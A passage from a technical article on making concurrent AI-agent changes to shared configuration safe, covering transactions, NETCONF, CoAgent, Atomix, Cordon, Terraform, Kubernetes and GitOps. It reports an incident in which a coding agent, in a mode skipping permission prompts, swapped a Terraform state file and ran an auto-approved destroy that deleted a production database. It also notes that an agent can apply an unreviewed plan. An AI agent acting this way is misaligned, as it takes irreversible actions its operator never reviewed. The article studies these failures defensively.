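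The restriction applies to `config.apply` as well as `config.patch`, so it also limits accidental changes. If the model miscopies a protected setting while rewriting the whole configuration, the tool rejects the write before it reaches the gateway. However, the agent can no longer make many changes its operator might reasonably request. For example, if the timeout isn't on the list, the operator has to raise it by hand.

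## What do transactions add when several settings must agree?

Two agents can leave a system in a wrong state even if they never write to the same object. In the canary case that Lyu and colleagues measured, agent A repaired the services with a faulty software image, while agent B's trial copy of one of them, `geo`, kept that image. A's final check listed the new copy, but A judged that it wasn't part of the incident. The copy wasn't running yet, so it triggered no alarm, and the fault would have appeared only when the next release sent it real traffic.

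Version tokens on the individual objects would not have stopped this. Nobody else had changed the services A repaired, and B created something new, so every token would have matched.

The run is not serializable, because running the two agents one at a time, in either order, would not match what happened. B read `geo`'s image before A repaired it, so B would have to come first. But A listed the services before B created the copy, so A would also have to come first. Databases can detect this kind of contradiction using a graph with an arrow between two jobs for each such requirement. If the arrows never form a loop, the run is serializable.

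Bernstein's conditions, which the computer scientist Arthur Bernstein published in 1966, determine in advance whether two operations can interfere at all. Let *R* be the set of things an operation reads and *W* the set it writes. Operations A and B are independent if all three of these overlaps are empty:

| Overlap | In the canary case | Empty? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| *W*(A) ∩ *W*(B) | A changes existing services, and B creates a new one | Yes |
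| *W*(A) ∩ *R*(B) | A writes `geo`'s image, and B reads it | No |
| *R*(A) ∩ *W*(B) | A reads the list of services, and B adds to it | No |

PatchOptic uses the same test for whether two agents' steps can run in either order. People often run several agents at once by giving each its own files to write, but this guarantees only the first condition.

Ordinary settings can go wrong in the same way, which database researchers call write skew. Suppose the proxy in front of the service must have a longer timeout than the service does. The service's timeout is 30 seconds and the proxy's is 50. One agent checks that 45 is less than 50 and raises the service's timeout to 45. At the same time, another checks that 40 is more than 30 and lowers the proxy's to 40. Each patch changes only one value and passes its own check, but together they make the proxy time out five seconds before the service.

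A serializable transaction that covers both each agent's check and its write prevents this, because the database detects the circular dependency and makes one agent start again. That agent then sees the other's change and finds that its own would break the rule. But this works only if both agents check. If the second agent lowers the proxy's timeout without reading the service's, the result is the same as running the first agent and then the second, so the database accepts it even if it breaks the rule.

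Transactions also help when one agent has to change two settings. Raising the service's timeout to 60 requires raising the proxy's to about 70, and a crash between two separate writes would leave only one timeout changed.

### How NETCONF stages a change

Network engineers have long had a configuration system with these features. NETCONF is a protocol for configuring routers and similar devices. Enns (2011), in *RFC 6241*, defines it with several optional features, which each device lists when a client connects. On a device with the relevant ones, an agent can change several settings together as follows:

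1. It locks the running configuration, which the device is using, and the candidate, a complete working copy. The device then refuses changes from all other sessions, including people and scripts at its command line.
2. It edits the candidate. The device's behaviour stays the same.
3. It asks the device to validate the candidate. The device checks at least the syntax, and may also catch missing values or references to things that don't exist.
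4. It commits the candidate, which becomes the running configuration. If the device can't apply all the changes, it must apply none.
5. It releases the locks.

A valid change can still cut the agent off. Suppose the agent reaches a router through the interface `Ethernet0/0` and deletes that interface's configuration. After an ordinary commit, the agent could not get back in to correct the mistake. NETCONF's answer is the confirmed commit:

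```xml
<commit>
  <confirmed/>
  <confirm-timeout>120</confirm-timeout>
</commit>
```

The router applies the change and waits 120 seconds for a confirming commit. The agent has lost its connection and can't send one, so the router restores the old configuration. It does so sooner if it detects that the session has ended, and also if it reboots while waiting. The default wait is ten minutes.

Some changes are expected to drop the connection, such as giving the router a new address. For these, the agent can add a `persist` token, which keeps the change in place after the session ends. The agent then reconnects at the new address and confirms the change with the same token. If it can't reconnect, the timer still restores the old address.

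The agent should open a second session to test its access before it confirms the change. A new firewall rule may block new connections but leave the current one working, so an agent that confirms over its existing session could make the lockout permanent.

### What a confirmed commit does not protect

The timer protects only against losing access. If the agent cuts off a customer but can still reach the router, it may well confirm the change. Reverting also doesn't recover traffic that the router has already dropped. Some devices keep a separate startup configuration, and the next reboot undoes even a confirmed change unless the agent has copied the running configuration there.

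Automatic reversal can also erase other people's work. Suppose the agent makes a confirmed commit at 10:00 without taking a lock, and a colleague changes another interface at 10:02. If the agent doesn't confirm, the router reverts at 10:10 to its configuration from before 10:00, which can erase the colleague's change along with the agent's. Enns therefore strongly recommends locking a shared configuration first. But a lock ends with the session that holds it, so if an agent uses a `persist` token and then loses its connection, the timer keeps running without the lock.

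Locks are also meant to be held only briefly. A device may close an idle session, which releases the lock and discards the uncommitted edits. An agent that locks the router and then thinks for several minutes may lose its edits.

Without a lock, clients share one candidate configuration. In *NETCONF and RESTCONF Private Candidate Datastores*, Cumming and Wills (2026) describe a case where one client edits an item, then a second client edits another and commits. The commit applies both edits, perhaps without the second client knowing about the first client's edit. They propose giving each session a private candidate, much like a branch in Git. When a client commits, the device merges the client's changes into the running configuration, but refuses if someone else has changed the same item since the client's copy was last synced with it.

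This rule tests only the first of Bernstein's conditions, so the two agents that changed different timeouts would both succeed unless the device enforced a rule relating the two timeouts. The proposal is not yet a standard. By July 2026 it had been in its working group's final round of comments for 17 months, according to Cumming and Wills's (2026) slides, *NETCONF/RESTCONF Private Candidates*. Version tokens for NETCONF were also still a draft when Lindblad (2025) revised *Transaction ID Mechanism for NETCONF*.

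A NETCONF transaction covers one device, but many changes involve several. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that a network can pass through unsafe states on the way to a correct one. If the first of two routers starts sending traffic to the second before the second is ready, that traffic is lost. The survey requires the network's state *x*ₜ to satisfy every rule, written I(*x*ₜ) = 1, at every time *t* from the start of the rollout to the end.

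Agents don't always use these protections, even where they exist. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (2026) presents a system of agents that writes router commands as text and leaves NETCONF to future work.

### Why locks and retries cost agents so much

Databases usually achieve serializability through either optimistic control, which checks for conflicts when a transaction tries to commit, or two-phase locking. Under two-phase locking, a transaction takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and holds them all until it commits. Several transactions can hold a shared lock on the same item, but an exclusive lock prevents any other transaction from locking the item.

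Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case under both, and under their own system, CoAgent:

| Method | What happened | Time | Canary's image |
| :-- | :-- | --: | :-- |
| One agent at a time | No overlap | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | Each agent missed the other's change | 31.8 s | Faulty |
| Two-phase locking | The agents blocked each other, and B started again | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Optimistic control | B finished, failed the check and started again | 63.7 s | Correct |
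| CoAgent | B learned of the repair and corrected one field | 32.8 s | Correct |

With locks, both agents began by reading widely, so each held shared locks on things the other needed to change. After about 16 seconds, A was waiting for B to release `geo` and B was waiting for A to release the list of services. The system broke this deadlock by cancelling B's work. Optimistic control let B finish but then discarded about 32 seconds of work, because A had repaired services that B had read when it first surveyed the cluster.

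Both methods are slow with agents, because waits and retries last as long as the model's computation. Agents also often read far more than they need, which causes more conflicts. Optimistic control needs private copies for unfinished changes, but nobody can make a private copy of a live cluster, so an agent repairing one has to apply a change to find out whether it works. Under locking, if a transaction is cancelled, its changes have already taken effect and somebody has to reverse them.

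A locking system can avoid the wait by dropping work instead, but this wastes what the model has already done. In a test in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent edited and another reviewed. The locking system discarded the reviewer's finished change in every session.

These drawbacks are smaller if the model chooses the new values before the transaction starts. To change the two timeouts, the model can choose 60 and 70, and a short program can then open a transaction, reread both settings, check the rule, write the values and commit. In the PostgreSQL tests by Zheng and colleagues, a serializable transaction of this kind took a median of 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.10 for a version check. It had to retry in every trial in which another process changed the record, but only code had to run again. This approach is probably the best choice for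 most settings. It doesn't suit jobs like A's, in which the model has to investigate before it can choose a change and nobody can write the check in advance.

### How CoAgent repairs a conflict

Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent for those jobs. It tells an agent when something the agent read has changed, and the model decides whether that matters. CoAgent doesn't block or restart agents. In the canary case, it notified B as soon as A repaired `geo`. B read the image again, saw that only the copy's image was out of date, and corrected it 6.4 seconds after A's write.

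Agents that rely only on change notices could keep updating their settings forever. Suppose a service and a proxy both have a timeout of 60. One agent must set the service's timeout to half the proxy's, and another must set the proxy's timeout to half the service's. Both read 60 and write 30. Each then receives a notice that the other timeout has changed and writes 15. Those writes trigger new notices, so both agents write 7.5, and so on.

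CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents when they start. It notifies each agent only of changes by agents ranked before it. If the service's agent has rank 1, it writes 30 and is finished. The proxy's agent, with rank 2, is notified of that change and writes 15. The result is the same as if the two had run one after the other in that order.

Writes take effect immediately, so they can arrive out of rank order. Suppose the rank 2 agent doubles the service's timeout from 30 to 60, and the rank 1 agent then sets it to 40. Running them in rank order would have given 80. CoAgent undoes the doubling, sets the timeout to 40 and has the doubling redone, which gives 80. If the rank 2 agent had instead set the timeout to 90, CoAgent would have recorded the late write of 40 without applying it, since 90 would have replaced it anyway.

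Undoing a write requires preparation, so each CoAgent tool has three parts. One saves what the undo will need, one makes the change, and one can reverse it. A tool that deletes a database, for instance, first saves a copy, because nothing could rebuild the data afterwards. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so CoAgent holds them back until every agent with an earlier rank has finished.

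The tools must also declare everything they read and write, so agents can't use an ordinary command line. A separate agent builds new tools on request. In a test on 71 cluster tasks, an agent with these tools completed 63, compared with 45 for an agent with a command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tools, which gave the agent a kind of checklist of likely faults. Conflicts between agents can't explain it, because only one agent did the tasks in each case.

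The main experiment used five office tasks and five cluster tasks from existing benchmarks, each paired with a second agent whose job would conflict with the task. Each pair ran ten times under each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model.

| Method | Speed, compared with one agent at a time | Token cost, compared with one agent at a time | Main problem |
| :-- | --: | --: | :-- |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
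| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Correct in about 5% fewer trials |

CoAgent kept most of the speed of uncoordinated agents and lost little accuracy. The researchers chose every pair of tasks to conflict, so the 13% does not measure how often agents interfere in ordinary use. They never tested more than two agents on these tasks.

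Lyu and colleagues prove that every CoAgent run is serializable, but the proof assumes that an agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether it matters and repairs everything that depended on the old value. In five of the 100 trials, the agent wrongly decided that the notice was irrelevant. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. At 5%, the chance of at least one wrong result in fourteen conflicts would be 51%. The researchers expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely. But for an access policy, where one mistake can let in the wrong person, it would be safer for a database or server to refuse the conflicting write.

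### Holding back effects until the end

Atomix and Cordon are more cautious and delay some of an agent's actions until its whole task is ready to commit. This matters most for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent has to raise both timeouts and then email customers that longer requests now work. If the second timeout change fails, the email should not go out.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides actions into three main classes. The system runs reversible actions, such as database writes, immediately and undoes them if the task fails. It postpones actions it can stage, such as writing a local file. It also holds back irreversible actions, such as emails, and returns only a notice to the agent that they are queued. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of everything the task read and changed. It commits once no earlier conflicting work can still arrive,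 provided nothing the task read has changed.

To test this, the researchers ran 500 tasks that should not have sent an email, for example because a step failed or timed out, or because the agent had relied on outdated data.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
| :-- | --: |
| No transaction | 500 |
| Undo completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
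| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but only after the researchers wrote special code for email. The bottom row matters to anyone using such a system because the protection depends on a developer classifying each tool correctly.

Mohammadi and colleagues also made four agents compete for the same orders in a simulated shop. Without coordination, the agents broke the shop's rules about five times per run. Locking each tool call separately hardly helped, with 4.9 violations, because no lock was held while an agent was planning. Atomix had no violations. In another test, 30% of tool calls failed at random, and Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Restoring checkpoints did about as well, with 16, so Atomix's advantage over checkpoints lies in the emails. The other methods completed at most two tasks cleanly.

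*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays more of a task's effects. It gives each task a shadow copy of the files the task changes and holds every outgoing message in an outbox. Before applying the changes or sending the messages, the system checks the task as a whole. It might find, for example, that a message summarizes a log that held a secret key, which a check of the message alone could miss.

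The researchers wrote 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows contain the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules describe, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks. On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

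Cordon also recovered more reliably from failed steps than Git did. After each of 15 deliberate failures, Cordon restored everything and the agent could continue. Git's usual command for restoring files ignores untracked files, so it left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could never continue.

The choice between these systems depends on whether the agent needs to see its change working. Under Cordon, an agent that raises the timeout reads 60 in its shadow copy while the service still uses 30. Other programs can't read the unfinished change, but the agent can't find out whether slow requests now succeed. CoAgent applies the change immediately, so the agent can test it, but other programs can see it immediately too. All three systems control only the actions that pass through them. If the deployment script edits `settings.json` directly, none of them can delay the edit.

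### How an undo can lose an update

When a change takes effect before the whole task has succeeded, the system needs a way to reverse it. Reversing a completed step with another action is called compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to sagas, a database technique that splits a long job into short transactions and gives each one an operation that undoes it. If the fourth step fails, the system undoes the third, then the second, then the first.

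A simple way to cancel a file edit is to put the old file back. Atomix does this for files it has already changed, and CoAgent reverses a change to a Kubernetes object by reapplying the earlier version. On a shared file, this can erase somebody else's work:

| Time | Action | `settings.json` afterwards |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 10:00 | Agent saves a copy of the file and changes only the timeout | timeout 60; hosts a, b |
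| 10:01 | Script adds `c.example` | timeout 60; hosts a, b, c |
| 10:10 | A later step fails, and the undo restores the saved copy | timeout 30; hosts a, b |

The agent's edit was precise, but its undo was a whole-document write from a ten-minute-old copy. With six other writes an hour, such an undo has a 63% chance of erasing something, the same as a whole-file edit with a ten-minute conflict window. CoAgent can avoid this loss by undoing later writes first and repeating them afterward, but only if it tracks those writes, and it would not track the script's.

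A better undo reverses only the edit, and only if the edit is still in place:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/timeout", "value": 60},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/timeout", "value": 30}
]
```

This JSON Patch doesn't change `c.example`. If a colleague has since raised the timeout to 90, the test fails and the timeout stays at 90. The test can't detect whether a colleague also wanted 60 and left the value unchanged, so an agent should report what it has undone.

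Even a precise undo can break a rule if someone else has relied on the change. Suppose the service's timeout is 30 and the proxy's is 50. One agent lowers the service's timeout to 10, and another agent lowers the proxy's to 20 in response. The first agent's task then fails, and its undo restores the service's timeout to 30, which breaks the rule because it is longer than the proxy's 20. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. Like any other write, the undo would have to check the rule in the same transaction that changes the value.

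Undoing a change also requires knowing which operation reverses it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises SagaLLM, an earlier system, for asking a language model to find that operation and its inputs, since the model can make them up. Saving the old value before the edit, as CoAgent's tools do, removes the need to guess. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

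## Does infrastructure as code make agents' changes safer?

Undoing a change requires a record of how things were before. Infrastructure as code (IaC) instead records how the system should be configured. People or agents write this description, called the desired state, in files that are usually under version control, and a tool changes the system to match. A difference between the desired state and the actual configuration is called drift.

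Suppose a repository holds the desired state of the web service, with a timeout of 30 and hosts a and b. An agent that wants a longer timeout edits this description and leaves the live settings alone. The tool then works through a loop:

1. **Compare.** The tool reads the live settings and finds a timeout of 30 where the description has 60.
2. **Plan.** It lists the changes that would remove the difference, in this case one.
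3. **Apply.** It makes those changes.

On the next pass, the tool finds no difference and does nothing. Applying a description *f* to a configuration *x* should therefore be idempotent, with *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). The wider aim is convergence, where repeated runs bring the system to the desired state from any starting point and then leave it there. If the agent loses its connection halfway through, it can therefore simply run the tool again, and the tool makes only the changes still missing.

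### Why two good descriptions can overwrite each other

Idempotence doesn't help when two descriptions disagree. Let the agent's description *f* contain a timeout of 60 and hosts a and b, and let the deployment team's description *g* contain a timeout of 30 and hosts a, b and c. Each is idempotent, but the order matters, because *f*(*g*(*x*)) has no `c.example` and *g*(*f*(*x*)) has the old timeout. If a timer runs both tools, the settings never come to rest:

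| Time | Description applied | Live settings afterwards |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 10:00 | Agent's | timeout 60; hosts a, b |
| 10:05 | Deployment team's | timeout 30; hosts a, b, c |
| 10:10 | Agent's | timeout 60; hosts a, b |

Each tool reports that it has corrected some drift. The same thing can happen with a single repository if an agent applies a description from a copy it downloaded yesterday, which amounts to overwriting the whole document based on a stale read.

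The conflict disappears if *f* covers only the timeout and *g* only the host list. No setting then appears in both descriptions, so *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), and applying them in either order gives a timeout of 60 and three hosts.

### Are configuration scripts really idempotent?

Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, tested scripts for Chef, a tool that runs scripts periodically to reverse outside changes. Chef's built-in operations, such as "this directory must exist", are idempotent, but scripts can also include ordinary shell commands. The researchers ran 298 public collections of scripts in containers, repeated parts of each run and recorded what changed. Of 4,112 tasks, 263 were not idempotent, and 92 collections (31%) had at least one such task. The researchers had picked popular collections with many shell commands, so the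 share may be lower across all Chef scripts.

One collection sets a machine's time zone. A task writes `UTC` to a file, and the next task reconfigures a package, which writes `Etc/UTC` to the same file. The pair passes the test *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) because every run ends with the same content, but every run changes the file twice.

In *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts*, Hanappi, Hummer and Dustdar (2016) require more than idempotence. Once a script has succeeded, no step of a later run may change the system, even briefly. A script that sets the timeout to 30 and then to 60 is idempotent but fails this test, because each later run briefly sets the timeout back to 30, and some requests may fail during that time.

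Their tool found five previously unknown faults in 101 modules for Puppet, a similar system. A module that installs the GlassFish application server works if it runs to the end. But if a run stops after unpacking the download and before installing it, the next run fails because the unpacking command prompts for permission to overwrite the files and gets no answer. An agent with a time limit could easily stop a run at that point.

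*Rehearsal* (2015) describes a tool that can prove Puppet scripts are idempotent without running them, provided they contain no shell commands. *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) studied projects that use newer tools, in which infrastructure is described in general-purpose programming languages, and found that idempotency faults were infrequent but persistent. The most common kind of defect was wrong configuration data. IaC offers little protection against that, because if someone enters a timeout of 6 instead of 60, the tool will apply it.

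### How Terraform makes a change

HashiCorp's Terraform had 62% of the IaC market in 2025, according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). Terraform works with the configuration files, the actual cloud resources and a state file. The state file lists the resources Terraform manages, with their identifiers and last known settings. Without it, Terraform can't match a database in the configuration files to the one already running.

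Suppose a cloud service holds the settings from `settings.json` and Terraform manages them as one resource. A careful change goes like this:

1. The agent changes the timeout to 60 in the configuration files.
2. It runs `terraform plan -out=change.tfplan`. Terraform reads the state file, checks the real resources and saves a list of proposed changes. The infrastructure stays as it is.
3. A person reads the plan, which should contain one change, from 30 to 60.
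4. The agent runs `terraform apply change.tfplan`. Terraform locks the state, checks that the plan is still current and makes only the changes in the plan.
5. Terraform records the result in the state file and releases the lock.

The plan, like the candidate configuration in NETCONF, lets somebody inspect a change before it takes effect. The check in step 4 works like a version token. Each state file has a lineage identifier that never changes and a serial number that rises with every new version. According to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform stores both in the saved plan and compares them with the latest state before applying the plan. HashiCorp's hosted service also discards a saved plan once another run has changed the state.

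An agent can easily lose this protection. If it runs `terraform apply` without naming the saved file, Terraform makes a new plan and asks for approval. According to HashiCorp's *Command: apply*, the `-auto-approve` option skips that request. An agent that shows its operator one plan and then runs `terraform apply -auto-approve` therefore applies a new plan that nobody has read.

### Which races does the lock cover?

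The lock prevents lost updates to the state file. In an example from freeCodeCamp, Sarah adds a subnet (a section of a network) while Marcus updates a gateway. Without a lock, Marcus's run can save a state file that lacks Sarah's subnet. The subnet still exists, but Terraform has no record of it, so its next plan includes building it again. With a lock, Marcus's run can't start until Sarah's has finished.

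According to HashiCorp's *State Locking*, Terraform automatically locks the state for any operation that could write to it, and stops if locking fails. But not every storage system for state files supports locking, and the option `-lock=false` turns it off. According to HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking*, Terraform also won't overwrite a state with one that has a different lineage or a lower serial number, unless the user adds `-force`.

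All these checks apply to the state file and to runs that share it. They don't apply when a person makes changes in the cloud provider's web console or an agent makes them with the provider's command-line tool, because those changes don't touch the state file.

| Other writer | Does the lock stop it? | Does Terraform notice? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| A Terraform run with the same state | Yes | Yes, a plan saved earlier becomes invalid |
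| A Terraform run with a different state that manages the same resource | No | Only as drift, in a later plan |
| A console change made before the plan | No | Yes, the plan proposes to reverse it |
| A console change made between plan and apply | No | Not until the next plan |
| A new resource created in the console | No | No, because the state file doesn't list it |

If the deployment script adds `c.example` directly through the cloud service before the agent makes its plan, the plan shows two changes: the new timeout and the removal of `c.example`. This is better than a whole-file rewrite, which gives no warning of the removal, but somebody has to read the plan and understand why the host is there.

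If the script adds the host after the agent has saved its plan, the state's serial number doesn't change, so Terraform accepts the plan. The result depends on the provider, the plug-in that translates Terraform's changes into calls to the cloud service. A provider that sends the whole resource deletes `c.example` immediately, while one that sends only the timeout leaves it in place, and the next plan proposes to remove it.

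### When the state file was missing

In February 2026, an agent destroyed a live system after working first without a state file and then with the wrong one. Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for data courses, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He had asked Claude Code to deploy a new website using the Terraform set-up that already ran the course platform. The agent recommended keeping the two apart, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by sharing a network. He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

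| Step | State file in use | What happened |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 | None | The plan listed many resources to create, although most of them already existed |
| 2 | New, with only the duplicates | Grigorev cancelled the run after Terraform had created some of them |
| 3 | New, with only the duplicates | The agent started to delete the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool |
| 4 | Old, with the course platform | The agent unpacked an archive from the old computer, which replaced the state file |
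| 5 | Old, with the course platform | The agent ran `terraform destroy`, and Terraform deleted the platform |

The plan in step 1 was a clear warning. Terraform proposed to build everything because it had no record of any existing resources. Grigorev noticed the long list and stopped the run, but some duplicates had already been created.

Nobody saw a comparable warning in step 5. The agent argued that destroying the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner because Terraform had created them. That would have been true with the state file from step 2. A destroy command also makes a plan, and the plan would have included the production database, but the command ran with automatic approval. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that he was using a mode that skips permission prompts.

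The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later. Fortune (2026) accurately traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, but left out the replaced state file and the unread plan.

A lock would not have helped, because only one run was active. The lineage check would not have helped either, because the agent replaced the file on disk without going through Terraform. Grigorev has since moved the state to shared storage, which would have prevented the duplicates. But `terraform destroy` would still have been unsafe as long as one state file covered both the website and the course platform. Separate state files would have limited the damage, as would the deletion protection he has now turned on for the database.

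### Who owns an access policy?

A Terraform resource can claim more of a shared document than the agent means to change. Google Cloud's access policies show this well, because Terraform offers several ways to manage them. Suppose an agent has to let Dana view a project. It could write this:

```hcl
resource "google_project_iam_member" "dana_viewer" {
  project = "shop"
  role    = "roles/viewer"
  member  = "user:dana@example.com"
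}
```

This resource owns a single fact, that Dana has the viewer role. Two similar resources own much more:

| Terraform resource | What it owns | What happens to a grant that a colleague made in the console |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| `google_project_iam_policy` | The project's entire policy | The next apply removes it |
| `google_project_iam_binding` | The full list of people with one role | The next apply removes it if it is for that role |
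| `google_project_iam_member` | One person's hold on one role | It stays |

An agent that picks `google_project_iam_policy` and lists only Dana proposes to remove everyone else, including service accounts, which is hard to guess from the resource's name. Mixing the resources also causes conflicts. If one team manages the whole policy and an agent adds Dana with a separate member resource, the team removes her every time it applies its configuration, and the agent adds her back every time it applies its own.

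The drawback of the member resource is that Terraform ignores grants it doesn't own, so if an attacker gives himself a role in the console, Terraform leaves it there. With the whole-policy resource, Terraform would show the grant as drift and propose removing it. An organisation that wants to catch such grants this way needs one complete description of the policy and must make every change through it. For an agent that only adds people, the member resource is much safer.

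Google's interface still replaces the whole policy. But to change a single member's access, the provider reads the policy, modifies it and writes it back with the version token, so the model doesn't have to copy anyone else's access.

### How Kubernetes records who manages each field

Terraform's division of ownership exists only in its own files, so someone working in the console can't see it. Kubernetes can record ownership in the shared object, using a feature called server-side apply. A client sends only the fields it needs to set, along with a name that identifies it as a field manager. The server merges those fields into the object and records which manager owns each one.

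Suppose a ConfigMap stores the timeout and the debug setting under separate keys, and a deployment tool called `deploy` has applied both. An agent now sends this, under the name `agent`:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ConfigMap
metadata:
  name: service-settings
data:
  timeout: "60"
```

| Request | Reply | Timeout | Owner of the timeout |
| :-- | :-- | --: | :-- |
| `deploy` applies 30 | Success | 30 | `deploy` |
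| `agent` applies 60 | Conflict with `deploy` | 30 | `deploy` |
| `agent` applies 60 and forces it | Success | 60 | `agent` |
| `deploy` applies 30 again | Conflict with `agent` | 60 | `agent` |

The conflict message names the field and its owner, which gives the agent a reason to ask before going further. The agent can drop the timeout from its request and leave the field to `deploy`, or send the value 30 and share ownership with `deploy`. If it forces the change, it overwrites the value and takes the field away from `deploy`. None of these options changes the debug setting, because the agent never sent it.

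A forced change to the timeout may not last. Kubernetes advises automatic controllers to force their own changes, since no person is there to resolve a conflict. If `deploy` is such a controller, its next run will overwrite the forced value.

Unlike `resourceVersion`, which detects any change to the object, the check compares owners, so an agent can change its own field even when the rest of the object has changed. But the protection works only if each agent has its own name. When two agents run `kubectl apply --server-side` without choosing a name, both appear as `kubectl`, and the server treats them as one manager. If one agent applies only the timeout and the other then applies only the debug setting, the server deletes the timeout because it is missing from the latest configuration applied as `kubectl`.

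Conflicts arise only for apply requests. An ordinary update or patch changes the field and takes ownership of it without warning. The server also can't assign separate owners to parts of a single string. If the ConfigMap holds all of `settings.json` under one key, the timeout and the host list have the same owner, much like the roles in Amazon's `aws-auth`.

### What happens to a direct repair under GitOps?

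In GitOps, a Git repository holds the desired state, and a controller in the cluster, such as Argo CD or Flux, continually compares the cluster with the repository and updates the cluster to match. An agent can therefore change a setting without write access to the cluster. It edits the file on a branch, perhaps with a span edit that changes only the value, and opens a pull request. Automated tests and a reviewer check the change, and the controller applies it after the merge.

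Git also catches many lost updates. It compares both branches with their common ancestor, so if the agent's branch still has the old host list, Git treats the list as unchanged by the agent. But all of `settings.json` is on one line, so if the script's change reaches the main branch first, Git reports a conflict and somebody has to combine the two edits. If the settings were on separate lines, well apart, Git would merge them automatically. This protection fails if the agent pastes its old copy of the file onto a new branch that already includes the script's change, because Git then treats the missing host as a deletion by the agent.

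The difficulty comes in an emergency, when an agent with access to the cluster repairs it directly:

| Time | Event | Repository | Live timeout |
| :-- | :-- | --: | --: |
| 10:00 | Requests start to fail | 30 | 30 |
| 10:02 | The agent sets the live timeout to 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 10:03 | The agent checks the service and reports success | 30 | 60 |
| 10:05 | The controller restores the desired state | 30 | 30 |

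The controller worked as intended, and the agent's report was accurate at the time. If the agent returns to the problem, it may find the old timeout, suspect that its write failed and repeat the write, and the controller will reverse the change again.

Argo CD reverses direct changes only if the operator has turned on self-healing. Without it, the repair can survive until someone merges an unrelated change, and the controller then applies the old timeout along with it. This delay may be worse than an immediate reversal, because by then nobody is watching the timeout. To last, the repair has to be merged into the repository. If there is no time for a review first, the operator can pause the controller, let the agent make the repair, and then merge the same change before restarting the controller.

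Agents are better at getting a system working than at making the repair last or cleaning up afterwards. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent program and model on twelve infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The tasks didn't involve GitOps, which should help repairs last because the controller reapplies the description in the repository. However, leftover resources that were never described in the repository can stay in the cluster unnoticed.

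### Do agents work better with code than with commands?

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways for an agent to manage virtual machines on Microsoft Azure. One agent wrote Python programs with Azure's software development kit, one wrote shell commands, one wrote Terraform files and one clicked through the web console. Each agent had to create machines, update existing ones and report on their condition. The web agent used GPT-4o, and the others used Azure Copilot, based on GPT-4.

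| Agent's interface | Creating: success (steps) | Updating: success (steps) | Monitoring: success (steps) |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Software kit | 67% (4.5) | 67% (2.0) | 80% (1.25) |
| Command line | 100% (1.6) | 67% (3.0) | 80% (1.0) |
| Terraform | 100% (2.0) | 33% (5.0) | 40% (2.5) |
| Web console | 33% (46.0) | 67% (20.0) | 100% (2.75) |

The Terraform agent did worst at updates, the task closest to changing a shared setting. The researchers attribute this to the models' context being too short to hold the whole state. But the Terraform agent did best on the hardest update, which required deleting a machine and recreating it with a different pricing type. It changed one attribute, and Terraform determined the steps. The other agents failed when they tried to save the old machine's disk image.

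The study had only three update tasks and used models that are now very old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current agents. It also measured whether the agent finished its task, not whether it damaged anything else or overwrote another writer's change, so it can't show which interface is safer. Its finding that each interface has its own strengths is more likely to last. But an agent that combines them, creating machines with Terraform and adjusting them from the command line, causes drift, meaning the machines no longer match their Terraform configuration.

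### Can an agent repair the description instead?

People have good reasons to bypass IaC. In interviews at a major cloud provider, Yang, Guan and colleagues found that engineers do so to fix an outage quickly, try out performance settings or turn on extra logging. Drift can also begin without anyone making a change outside IaC. *RIVA* (2026) notes that a fault in a provider's interface can leave a new resource with missing or wrong attributes without raising an error.

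When the outside change is the right one, the description has to catch up. If an engineer has raised the live timeout to 60 during an outage, somebody must put 60 into the Terraform files before the next apply restores 30. Yang, Guan and colleagues built NSync to do this with an agent:

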